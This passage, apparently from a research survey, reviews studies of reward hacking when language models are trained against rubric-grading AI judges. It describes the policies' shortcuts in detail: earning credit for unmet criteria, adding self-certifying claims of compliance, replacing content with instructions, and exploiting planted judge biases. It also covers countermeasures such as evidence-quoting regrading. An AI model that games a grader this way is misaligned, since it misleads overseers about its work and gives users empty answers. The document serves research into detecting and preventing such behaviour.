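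Plain agreement has the same weakness. If an answer fails three criteria in four, a judge that fails every criterion agrees with the panel 75% of the time, a higher rate than Qwen3-30B-A3B's. One of Asgari and colleagues' rubrics passed only 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. Its accuracy was 89% on a test set in which nine out of ten reports were flawed, but 52%, hardly better than chance, on a balanced set.

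Mahmoud and colleagues therefore use macro-F1 to compare the judge with people. The F1 score for a class, here "pass" or "fail", is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that are right) and recall (the share of true cases of that class that the judge identifies). Macro-F1 averages the two classes' scores with equal weight, however common each class is. The judge that answers "fail" every time gets an F1 of 86 for "fail" and 0 for "pass", so its macro-F1 is 43.

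Medical and science experts marked criteria as passed or failed for 100 prompts in each field, giving about 3,200 verdicts per field. The three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 against these labels. Mahmoud and colleagues say this is within the range of agreement between human graders on HealthBench and on PRBench, a similar benchmark for professional work. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

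GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, level with the panel. The panel isn't measurably better than GPT-OSS-120B at applying a rubric, so in the runs that used that model for training, the panel is valuable mainly because it is independent. GPT-4o-mini is only three to seven points behind, a modest difference given how differently the two training judges behave once a policy optimises against them.

The panel's members agree with one another much more closely than with the experts. Each matches the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. Some of this agreement must consist of shared mistakes, or at least shared departures from the experts. If three judges each rejected 80% of the criteria that experts had failed, and erred independently, all three would reject only about 51% of those criteria ($0.8^3$), and unanimous rejection would match the experts' verdicts poorly. The unanimous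 signal actually scored 80.5 and 80.3, about the same as each model alone.

When three models all reject an expert's label, the label itself may be debatable, since experts also disagree among themselves, as Borgohain and Mariathas found for the physicians behind HealthBench. But these shared disagreements weaken Mahmoud and colleagues' claim that their exploitation rates are lower bounds on the true rate of incorrect credit. They count credit as incorrect only when every judge rejects the criterion, which gives a lower bound if unanimous rejections are nearly always right. With a macro-F1 of about 80, some unanimous rejections are of criteria that an expert would have passed.

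The human labels also cover different material, namely answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo and rubrics from outside RubricHub. They show that the panel can apply a medical or scientific rubric about as well as people can, but they don't test it on the long, heavily optimised answers that a policy produces late in training, where the panel's errors would matter most.

Tian and colleagues show that errors common to all the judges are hard to catch, because a feature that raises every judge's score by the same amount leaves the differences between judges unchanged. Any test based on those differences then has a false-alarm rate and a miss rate that add up to at least 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. If GPT-4o-mini and all three panel members gave equally high scores to a polished but false explanation, the gap would be zero and the explanation would count as an improvement on every measure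 in this section. Mahmoud and colleagues treat their panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth, and say that they can't rule out such failures.

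## When the training judge credits criteria the answer does not meet

GPT-4o-mini scored only a few points below the panel when both were compared with human experts. But when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the new credit the policy was earning by the end was for criteria that the whole panel judged unmet.

The comparison used four training runs. In each, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, and either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B checked the answers against RubricHub's rubrics. All other settings were the same, including 16 answers per prompt and five passes through the prompts. A difference between two runs in the same subject should therefore come from the training judge, although chance may contribute because each configuration was run only once.

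### A weak and a strong training judge

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose steeply in both medicine and science. The panel's score for the same answers rose much less. In medicine it went from 0.246 before training to 0.379 at step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. In science it went from 0.302 to 0.357 and levelled off. The exploitation rate, which is the share of newly credited weight that the whole panel rejects, rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

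When GPT-OSS-120B was the training judge, its scores stayed close to the panel's. The exploitation rate was between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

The medical policy may not have learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B at all. On the untrained model's medical answers, this judge gave false credit on 4.8% of the criteria. If the panel accepts about 25% of the criteria, roughly 18% of the judge's credits were wrong before training, which is in the middle of the range seen during training. The same estimate for science is 17%, slightly below the observed range.

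For GPT-4o-mini in science, the estimate is about 44%, well below the 63% at the first measurement. The policy may have started exploiting the judge within the first few dozen steps. Or new credits may simply be less reliable than old ones, because the judge had already credited the criteria that the untrained model clearly met.

The policy could have earned more credit by meeting more criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the untrained model's instructions, the panel scored its answers 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science. Any model does better when it can see the criteria, but these scores are about twice the highest that the policies trained with GPT-4o-mini reached without them.

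HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, provides a separate check. These are the scores of the two medical policies on 1,000 conversations, in percent:

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 50 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The choice of judge made no difference for the first 50 steps. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini then peaked at step 200 and declined, while the policy trained with the other judge kept improving until step 350 and held nearly all of its gain. Mahmoud and colleagues put the decline at 25% of the gain up to the peak, but it is about 19% by their own scores. A loss of 1.5 points in a single run is modest, and the policy still finished well above the untrained model. The difference of almost 4 points between the two policies at step 450 is better evidence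 of how much a weak judge hurts training.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In both, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points. The larger models earned higher scores from the panel, but the share of false credit among their new credits grew just as fast. The similar results across three separate runs make up a little for the lack of repeated seeds, but all three models belong to the Qwen2.5 family.

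### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected every case in which the training judge, either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B, gave credit and all three panel members refused it. The four runs produced 53,447 such cases, about seven times as many under GPT-4o-mini as under GPT-OSS-120B. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and all the judges' explanations, then wrote one sentence on why the training judge had failed. Mahmoud and colleagues grouped these sentences into three types with two subtypes each, and GPT-5.4-nano assigned the cases to them.

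Yang and colleagues reproduce a rubric from RubricHub that can illustrate the types. It is for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation at the elbow. The requirements below come from that rubric, but the answers are hypothetical.

| Type of false credit | The rubric requires | The answer offers | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion is met | Much less common after age 5 and very rare after age 7 | "It is much less common after age 5." | 36.0% |
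| Something implied is treated as stated | Unlikely in older children because the bone widens and the ligament strengthens | "Older children rarely get it." | 34.6% |
| A related topic is accepted for the precise claim | Most frequent between ages 2 and 3 | "The risk depends on the child's age." | 29.4% |

In the first type, the judge usually accepts one of two required conditions and overlooks the other, which happens in 32.9% of all cases. In the rest of this type, 3.1% of all cases, the criterion requires a number of items, such as three anatomical factors, and the answer gives fewer. The judge is failing to follow a clear instruction in both subtypes, because the grading prompt tells it to give credit only if every part is met, except for examples introduced by phrases such as "for example".

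Checking a whole rubric in a single call is unlikely to be the main reason a judge credits criteria the answer does not meet. When Mahmoud and colleagues graded each criterion separately on their expert-labelled medical answers, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

The second type includes claims without the required reason, as in the table (16.6% of cases), and claims that the answer never makes (17.9%). For example, a rubric might require the answer to give the medical name of an injury, radial head subluxation, but the answer might only describe a toddler whose elbow slips partly out of place when an adult pulls on the arm. A doctor could identify the injury from that description, and so could the judge, but a parent reading it would not learn the name.

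In most cases of the third type, the judge credits the answer for being on the right topic (21.1%). In the other 8.3%, it accepts a specific but different claim, such as that the injury is most frequent between ages 1 and 4.

The types overlap. A criterion that requires a claim and a reason is also a compound criterion, so another classifier might well move cases from the second type to the first. The cases also differ greatly in importance. The nursemaid's elbow rubric requires each of two medical names to appear at least twice. A judge that credits an answer for using each name once has made a mistake, but the mistake doesn't harm parents.

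The mix of failure types barely changed during training and was nearly the same in both subjects and under both judges. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the failures come from rubric checking in general rather than from one model's blind spots. That may be right, but the evidence comes from only two models, both from OpenAI. The classification method may also have made the cases look more alike. The prompt told GPT-5.4 to describe only the logical structure of the failure, without any medical or scientific content. It also presupposed that the training judge was wrong, and GPT-5.4 was one of the three judges that had rejected the criterion.

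If the mix of mistakes really is stable, developers could test a judge on the untrained model's answers and expect to see the same kinds of mistakes that become more common during training.

### Falling scores on new benchmarks

Yang and colleagues found a larger decline when they tested policies on benchmarks outside the training data. They were studying a remedy that randomly omits criteria from the reward, but their baseline runs used the full rubric at every step. GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the independent judge.

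In the medical run with Qwen3-8B, the scores that GPT-4o-mini and Sonnet gave on HealthBench Hard rose together until about step 240. Sonnet's score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, Sonnet's score on ResearchQA peaked near step 200 and had fallen about 22 points by step 600.

The pattern was similar for smaller models. This table gives Sonnet's highest score, its average over steps 400 to 600, and the average gap over the same steps:

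| Policy | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late average | Medicine: gap | Science: peak | Science: late average | Science: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 41.6 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 50.3 | 34.4 | 48.1 |

The medical declines of 3 to 5 points are probably a little exaggerated, since each peak is the best of about thirty measurements. The science declines of 16 to 22 points are far too large for that to matter much. Meanwhile, the 8-billion-parameter policies were earning average rewards of 98.0% in medicine and 94.8% in science on their training prompts, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought the training had almost completely succeeded.

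The gap is wider for smaller models. Mahmoud and colleagues also found smaller gaps in their larger models, even though exploitation rose equally across the three sizes they tested, from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The gaps were smaller because the training reward ended at about the same level for all three sizes, while the panel's score was higher for the larger ones. A more capable policy meets more criteria, but it can still learn to get credit for criteria it doesn't meet.

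Yang and colleagues trained for 600 steps, about 1.3 passes through the training prompts, so the medical peak at step 240 came after roughly half a pass. Because the policy was still seeing most prompts for the first time, it can't have been memorising answers to individual prompts and must have learned habits that earn credit on many of them.

Yang and colleagues suggest that this happens because many rubrics share general criteria, such as being well organised. A policy that starts every answer with a bulleted summary can earn credit for organisation whatever the summary contains, and training reinforces this opening on every prompt with a similar criterion. Late in the science run, every answer from the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the length limit. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini accepted 89.5% of the criteria on these answers, but Sonnet rejected nearly half of those GPT-4o-mini had accepted.

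### Newer judges and vacuous credit

GPT-4o-mini is a model from 2024, so a 40-point gap does not describe current judges in general. In a comparison made before training, Mahmoud and colleagues found two newer small models less lenient. GPT-4o-mini gave false credit on 10.3% of medical and 19.8% of science criteria, compared with 7.7% and 8.4% for GPT-5-mini and 7.7% and 13.0% for GPT-5-nano. These rates come from an untrained model's answers, so they don't show how accurate the newer judges remain once a policy has trained against them.

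In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and again with the much newer GPT-5.4-mini. They had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade the policies on separate prompts, and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. In both runs the training reward rose while the panel's score fell. The panel used a different grading prompt from the training judge, but that alone is unlikely to move the two scores in opposite directions. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, so the problem isn't confined to machine-written rubrics.

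Fan and Yoon looked at individual verdicts and found cases where the judge gave credit for content that was entirely missing. One patient asked how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, a small tube that keeps an artery open, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The answer said only that guidelines differ between regions and gave no schedule, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

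They call this vacuous credit. Let $m_k$ be 1 if the judge credits criterion $k$, and let $e_k$ be 1 if the answer completely omits the required information or action. With weights $w_k$ and a highest possible score of $P$ points, the part of the reward that comes from vacuous credit is

$$v = \frac{1}{P}\sum_k w_k\, m_k\, e_k$$

The sum covers only criteria that require specific information or a specific action. If asking for the patient's location is worth 3 points out of 10, the stent answer receives 0.3 for a question it never asked. Vacuous credit is narrower than overclaiming. It excludes cases where an answer gives the wrong dose or only half of what a criterion requires, because the answer has not completely omitted the content.

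To test whether credit depends on the required content, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had passed during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited copies of each. In one it deleted everything that met a particular criterion and left the general statements around it. In the other, the control, it deleted general statements and left the required content. The judges then graded the copies. These are the shares of the original credits that survived:

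| Judge | Required content deleted | General statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The control matters because a judge may change some verdicts after any edit. GPT-4o-mini withdrew 6.9% of its credits after an irrelevant deletion and 18.0% after the deletion of content the criterion required. The required content therefore had only a small effect on its verdicts, about 11 points. The effect was larger for GPT-5.4-mini, about 25 points, but it still kept more than two thirds of its credits after the required content was deleted.

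These figures show how often a judge keeps a credit after GPT-5.5 has deleted the content supporting it, so they don't mean that 82% of GPT-4o-mini's credits are false. Some answers may never have met the criterion, leaving little to delete, and GPT-5.5 may sometimes have missed some of the content. Both would make the judges look worse than they are.

Even so, the contrast with ordinary grading is large. In Mahmoud and colleagues' test on untrained answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about one in seven of the medical criteria that the panel rejected. The rubrics and prompts also differed, but much of the contrast probably comes from the text around the missing content. An edited answer still discusses the right subject in the right tone, and a judge can easily mistake this for the content itself.

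Another possible cause is that the criterion itself contains the correct answer. A typical medical criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Because the criterion supplies this fact, the judge may credit an answer that only hints at it.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, tested a related effect on questions about images. They wrote 250 responses that reasoned about a question but never gave a final answer. Their judge's false-credit rate was 11.5% when it was given neither the image nor the expected values for criteria with a checkable answer, 14.1% when it was given the image, and 15.7% when it was given the expected values. Its accuracy on ordinary responses stayed between 94.6% and 95.0% in all these conditions, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the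 problem.

### What one false award does to a group

GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so a false credit affects all of them. Suppose four answers to one prompt deserve rewards of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, and the judge wrongly adds 0.3 to the first:

| Answer | Deserved reward | Deviation from mean | Advantage | Actual reward | Deviation from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
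| 1 | 0.4 | −0.100 | −1.41 | 0.7 | +0.125 | +1.51 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.075 | −0.90 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.100 | +1.41 | 0.6 | +0.025 | +0.30 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.075 | −0.90 |

The false credit raises the group's mean from 0.5 to 0.575. The worst answer now has the largest advantage, so the update makes it more likely instead of less. The two average answers fall below the new mean, so the update makes them less likely even though the judge graded them correctly. The best answer keeps a positive advantage, but only about a fifth of what it would have had under correct grading.

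A false award of size $e$ to one answer in a group of $G$ raises that answer's deviation by $e(1-1/G)$ and lowers every other answer's by $e/G$. With 16 answers, the false 0.3 would raise the first answer's deviation by 0.28 and lower the others by 0.02 each. A larger group therefore reduces the effect on the other answers, but it doesn't stop the update from reinforcing the wrong one. Fan and Yoon report that removing a single false award from a recorded group can reverse the sign of an answer's advantage, but they don't report how often this happens.

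If every answer in the group receives the same false award, the deviations don't change. The error then favors no answer, but it also removes any reason to meet the criterion. In the stent example, if the judge credits every answer that mentions regional differences, an answer that asks where the patient lives gets no extra credit for doing so.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. That probably depends on the kind of error. If a judge makes mistakes at random, better answers still earn higher rewards on average, and the mistakes largely cancel out over many groups. If the same kind of text triggers the mistake every time, the mistakes don't cancel out, and the policy can learn to write that text. The failures that Mahmoud and colleagues and Fan and Yoon describe look mostly like the second kind.

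### Tying credit to evidence

Fan and Yoon's remedy, MetaRubric, asks the judge for three scores between 0 and 1 on each criterion. Satisfaction measures whether the answer fulfils the requirement, coverage whether it contains the required information or action, and support whether the answer and the permitted evidence back this up. A criterion then earns no more than its lowest score:

$$\text{credit} = \min(\text{satisfaction},\ \text{coverage},\ \text{support})$$

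If the judge gives the stent answer 1 for satisfaction but notices that the answer never asks for the location, the coverage score is 0, which makes the credit 0. The other scores detect different mistakes. For example, an answer that states the wrong sample size for a study covers the topic but fails on satisfaction.

The program also caps the rubric reward at a score for how well the evidence supports all of the answer's claims, including those that no criterion mentions. It then multiplies the reward by a factor between 0.5 and 1, which depends on the lowest of the answer's scores for relevance, coherence and concision.

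Part of the reward doesn't depend on the judge. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reads the policy's answer and uses it to answer multiple-choice questions about facts that the answer should contain. Fan and Yoon keep only training questions that the small model gets wrong without the policy's answer. The share of multiple-choice questions the small model gets right, weighted by importance, counts 0.3 times as much as the rubric reward.

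MetaRubric also pairs each prompt with a copy in which one relevant fact is different, such as the patient's age, so that a generic answer is less likely to satisfy both rubrics. Between stages of training, it gives more weight to the groups of criteria that the policy fails most often. It also clarifies loose wording at this point, so "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". A new wording must make the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on held-out answers, and a separate review must confirm that the requirement has not changed.

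Fan and Yoon tested the trained policies on HealthBench Hard, where they report only the score for accuracy, and on PubMedQA, a set of 500 yes, no or maybe questions about medical research abstracts. PubMedQA has fixed correct answers, so a lenient judge can't inflate its scores. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO and one of three alternative training algorithms in the comparison. All scores are percentages:

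| Starting model | Test | Untrained | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | PubMedQA | 52.6 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench Hard | 8.8 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | PubMedQA | 44.2 | 70.0 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | HealthBench Hard | 4.2 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b | PubMedQA | 48.0 | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| Gemma-e2b | HealthBench Hard | 11.2 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

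MetaRubric consistently improves on GRPO, by 6 to 20 points on PubMedQA and about 3 on HealthBench Hard. But Dr. GRPO achieves most of these gains too, and slightly more in one case. With Qwen3-8B, it answers only two fewer PubMedQA questions correctly than MetaRubric. Much of MetaRubric's gain could therefore come from replacing a weak baseline. Fan and Yoon also trained each configuration only once.

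In a more specific test, removing the evidence checks lowered Qwen3-4B's HealthBench Hard score by 1.22 points, about half of MetaRubric's gain over GRPO. This suggests that the checks help, though the result again comes from single runs. Fan and Yoon also trained the same model from the start on the final, clarified rubric, which they kept fixed. It scored 9.0, below the 10.6 that ordinary GRPO reached. They suggest that the rubric has to change along with the policy's mistakes, but chance variation between runs could also explain the lower score.

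It's also unclear how much MetaRubric reduces vacuous credit itself. The same judge gives all three scores for a criterion in one call, so if it mistakes a general remark for the required action when scoring satisfaction, it may make the same mistake when scoring coverage. Fan and Yoon could have tested this directly by repeating the deletion test with the three-score judge, but they ran it only with the original one. In the HealthBench configuration they describe, GPT-5.4-mini gave the rewards and GPT-5.5 graded the final answers. Both are OpenAI models and may share some of the same leniency.

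*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) changes how the verdicts are combined. For each criterion, the judge gives a verdict and a probability that the criterion holds, and a probabilistic graphical model aggregates the results. The paper's evaluation has a similar weakness, since Qwen3-8B grades during training and Qwen3-32B grades the final policy with the same prompt. An improvement in the score from Qwen3-32B could partly reflect errors that the two judges share.

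Yu and colleagues use a program instead of the judge to check criteria that have a definite answer, such as a number or a time. A model extracts the value from the response without seeing the expected one, and the program compares the two. Without the program, the rate of false credit rose from 11.5% to 15.1% for responses that gave no final answer, and from 18.0% to 21.2% for responses written to deceive the judge. They also trained the judge on verdicts from several stronger models, which raised its accuracy on individual criteria from 71.7% to 95.0%.

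Some criteria in the nursemaid's elbow rubric would suit this method, such as the age range in which the injury is most common. About 61% of the criteria in Yu and colleagues' data for training the judge had a value that a program could check. The share is probably lower for medical conversations, and a judge would still need to read the answer to check a criterion such as asking where the patient lives.

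## Answers that praise themselves or claim to meet the criteria

The judge in the stent example gave credit for a question that wasn't in the answer, and nothing in the answer encouraged the mistake. Policies can also learn to write text that encourages such mistakes. An answer may end with a statement that it is accurate and complete, or introduce a derivation that never appears. This is self-certification. It is a property of the text, unlike an overclaim, which is a property of the grading.

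Self-certification and overclaiming can occur separately. An answer that meets every criterion and then says so contains self-certification but earns no false credit. A judge that gives full credit for a compound criterion when only half of it is met overclaims, even if the answer says nothing about itself. Self-certification causes an overclaim when the judge treats the claim as evidence. Suppose a criterion worth 5 points out of 20 requires a worked example, and the answer claims to include one but doesn't. Because the claim closely resembles the criterion, the judge may accept it as a match, which would raise the reward by 0.25.

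A general claim to have met all the requirements can raise the reward more than a claim about one criterion, because it may change several verdicts at once. It also fits any prompt, so a policy can use it without any knowledge of the subject, such as haemophilia or stents. Criteria such as thoroughness and good organisation are probably more exposed to these claims, because no single passage proves that an answer meets them. The judge has to form an overall impression, which the answer's description of itself can influence.

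### Early sightings and countermeasures

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, where they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on creative, emotional and instruction-following tasks with a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics. Early training covered only a few skills, and the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers collected the answers with abnormally high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks into types, and wrote a filter for the later stages of training.

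The filter checks for praise of the user's question in the first sentence and praise of the answer anywhere in the text. Flattering the user may help on tasks that reward warmth, even though it doesn't claim that the answer meets a criterion. Huang and colleagues consider creative and empathetic tasks especially prone to reward hacking. The filter's instructions permit calling physics an objective science, because that describes the subject, but not calling the answer objective. Any answer the filter catches receives a reward of zero.

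Huang and colleagues say that the filter prevented sudden jumps in reward that had made further training useless, and that it let them train for longer. They don't give figures for runs with and without it. Their finished model gained 5.2 points on average across seven benchmarks, but this gain comes from the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

Three months later, He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, described similar behaviour in Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that they were training to follow complicated instructions. The model began to add assurances that it had followed all the instructions, sometimes with long evaluations of its own work. The reward was 1 if the judge found every criterion met and 0 otherwise, so a false claim that convinced the judge on the last unmet criterion could raise the reward from 0 to 1.

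One example is a request for number jokes for a kindergarten class. The policy attached notes to most of its jokes explaining which requirements they met, added a paragraph on how the whole set complied, revised one joke, and then reprinted the set more than once. In another example, the policy followed a party invitation with a count of its exclamation marks and a series of rewritten versions. A teacher or parent would have to delete most of this text before using the answer.

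He and colleagues trained the judge on experts' verdicts, first by having it imitate the experts on about 5,000 prompts and then with reinforcement learning on about 14,000. This raised its F1 score against human labels from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.723. They also added two criteria to every rubric. One requires the answer to be free of artifacts such as wordy self-evaluation, and the other requires its last sentence to be complete.

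The reward requires every criterion to be met, so failing either added criterion reduces it to zero, much as the filter in *Rubric Anchors* does. The same criteria would be weaker in a weighted sum. An answer that lost 2 points for self-evaluation would still gain 4 overall if the self-evaluation led the judge to award 6 points for missing content.

*AdvancedIF* says that the added criteria fully solved the problem in its experiments, but it supports this by comparing sample answers and doesn't measure how often answers certify themselves. The higher F1 score shows that the trained judge agrees better with experts in general, not how often it resists a false claim. Mahmoud and colleagues cite the *AdvancedIF* observations as an early sign of reward hacking in rubric training, and note that there was still no systematic study.

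### Grading again with quoted evidence

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, measured how much of a high rubric score disappeared under stricter grading. The paper is mainly about how to prepare a model for rubric training. In supervised fine-tuning, the usual method, a larger teacher model sees the rubric and writes complete answers, and the smaller student learns to reproduce them. In on-policy distillation, the method they prefer, the student writes the answers and learns to match the next-token probabilities of a teacher that sees the rubric. After either method, the student goes through reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the training judge.

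On RubricHub's science questions, the two preparations led to very different answers after 600 steps of reinforcement learning. A search for keywords and phrases flagged references to the rubric or claims of correctness in 75.2% of the fine-tuned student's answers and 1.7% of the distilled student's. When one question asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the fine-tuned student earned full marks for claiming to provide it, while the distilled student gave explicit formulas and scored 0.648.

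Wang, Shi and colleagues then had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged answers. They instructed it not to give credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone, and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for the content. They then calculated the score from the remaining credits using the original weights.

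| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

Most of the drop came from the judge's new verdicts, which lowered the fine-tuned student's score to 0.422. Checking the quotations lowered it by only another 0.018. The same judge model could therefore withhold much of the credit it had given earlier, once its instructions specified what to look for.

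The judge rescored only the flagged answers. The fine-tuned student, with 75.2% of its answers flagged, lost an average of about 0.57 per flagged answer, which is very large on a scale from 0 to 1. The distilled student had only 1.7% of its answers flagged, so its average score could have fallen by at most about 0.017. Its nearly unchanged score therefore mainly reflects how few answers the keyword search flagged. If it had learned a trick that used different words, this analysis would have missed it.

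In a broader comparison in the same paper, GPT-4o-mini applied evidence-based grading to every answer on 500 held-out science questions. The distilled students still scored higher, but by much less: 0.829 against 0.815 for models with 7 billion parameters, and 0.735 against 0.682 for models with 3 billion. It isn't clear why the difference is so much smaller. GPT-4o-mini was a lenient judge of science criteria in earlier tests, and here it could withdraw credit only when highly confident that an answer had replaced content with claims. The two analyses also used different answers.

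Regrading shows that the original judge gave credit without enough support, but it doesn't prove that the answers' claims about themselves caused the error. The original instructions asked for true-or-false verdicts without explanations. Having to find a quotation could make a judge stricter about all missing content, whether or not the answer praised itself. In Fan and Yoon's earlier deletion test, judges kept most of the credits they had given even after the required content was removed. A more direct test would delete the self-certifying sentences and have the original judge grade the rest of each answer.

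False credit had also removed much of the training signal. At step 600, all eight answers had full marks in 41.2% of the fine-tuned student's groups, so in those groups an answer with a real derivation scored no higher on the rubric than one that only claimed to have it. Length penalties and other parts of the reward could still separate the answers.

Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that the problem began with the teacher's answers. The teacher saw the rubric and was told to maximise its score, so it may have mixed claims of compliance with real content despite also being told not to mention the rubric. The student could have copied this habit during fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning could then have strengthened it. Such fine-tuning can't be necessary, since He and colleagues saw self-certification without it.

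A second run supports the idea that the teacher's instructions matter. When the teacher was asked only to write a complete answer, not to maximise a score, the student learned a different shortcut during reinforcement learning: it wrote instructions for composing an answer instead of the answer itself. One response, which scored 30 out of 30, told the reader to provide an explanation and a numerical example about wear in solid-state drives but supplied neither.

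By step 896, a rule for detecting answers with many bullet points that begin with commands flagged 42.6% of this student's answers. Regrading lowered the student's average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The rule also flags legitimate practical advice, so not every flagged answer is reward hacking. A filter for self-praise would miss outlines of this kind because they contain no self-praise. Requiring a quotation works against both shortcuts because it tests whether the content is there.

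### Planting a preference in the judge

In ordinary training, a judge has many biases, and researchers don't know beforehand which of them a policy will exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by planting a known bias in the judge. They call their experimental setting CHERRL.

Qwen3.5-27B evaluates each answer in two roles. As the clean judge, it scores the answer against the rubric. As the biased judge, it checks only whether the answer contains the planted pattern and returns $b = 1$ if it does and $b = 0$ if it doesn't. The training reward is

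$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

The policy learns from the sum of the clean score and the bonus. The researchers record each separately, so they can see directly if more answers earn the bonus while the clean score stalls or falls.

"Clean" means only that the score contains no planted bonus. Qwen3.5-27B may still have weaknesses, including some tolerance for self-praise. Two of the researchers used the same rubrics to grade answers from 24 randomly chosen training steps. Their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is reasonably close, but this check didn't specifically test whether the planted patterns affect the clean judge's scores.

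The four planted preferences were for particular words, phrases of blessing, explicit self-praise, and a fixed output structure. Wang, Hao and colleagues paired each preference with each of two tasks, instruction following (using the VerInstruct dataset) and medical conversation (using HealthBench). In each of the eight resulting runs, they trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO.

They defined reward hacking as starting when the average biased reward exceeded the average clean reward by a set amount and, at the same time, the pattern appeared in a set share of the answers with the highest biased rewards. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, with differences of 0.08 to 0.12 and shares of 15% to 30%, and chose the step that came up most often. They needed a definite starting point partly because they also used the runs to test an agent that reads training logs.

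Since each bonus is worth 0.5, a difference of 0.08 to 0.12 means that 16% to 24% of answers earned it. The starting point therefore marks when the pattern had spread to that share of answers, whether or not the clean score had fallen. After that point, the biased reward kept rising in the hacked runs while the clean score levelled off or declined.

Six of the eight runs met the definition. The table gives the step at which hacking began and the policy's later test score, which comes from IFBench for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine:

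| Task | Planted preference | Hacking began | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Untrained model | – | 31.7 |
| Instruction following | None (clean training) | – | 33.3 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Fixed structure | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| Instruction following | Blessing phrases | Not observed | – |
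| Medicine | Untrained model | – | 42.8 |
| Medicine | None (clean training) | – | 47.4 |
| Medicine | Blessing phrases | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| Medicine | Particular words | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | Step 460 | 36.1 |
| Medicine | Fixed structure | Not observed | – |

Self-praise did the most damage in both tasks. On HealthBench, the policy trained with this bonus scored 11.3 points below the policy with clean training and 6.7 points below the untrained model. The medical policies that learned particular words or blessing phrases lost most of the benefit of training but didn't fall below the untrained model.

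The size of the loss is surprising, because the policy could have earned both the rubric points and the bonus by adding a sentence of self-praise to a complete medical answer. The experiment doesn't show why the policy's answers became worse instead.

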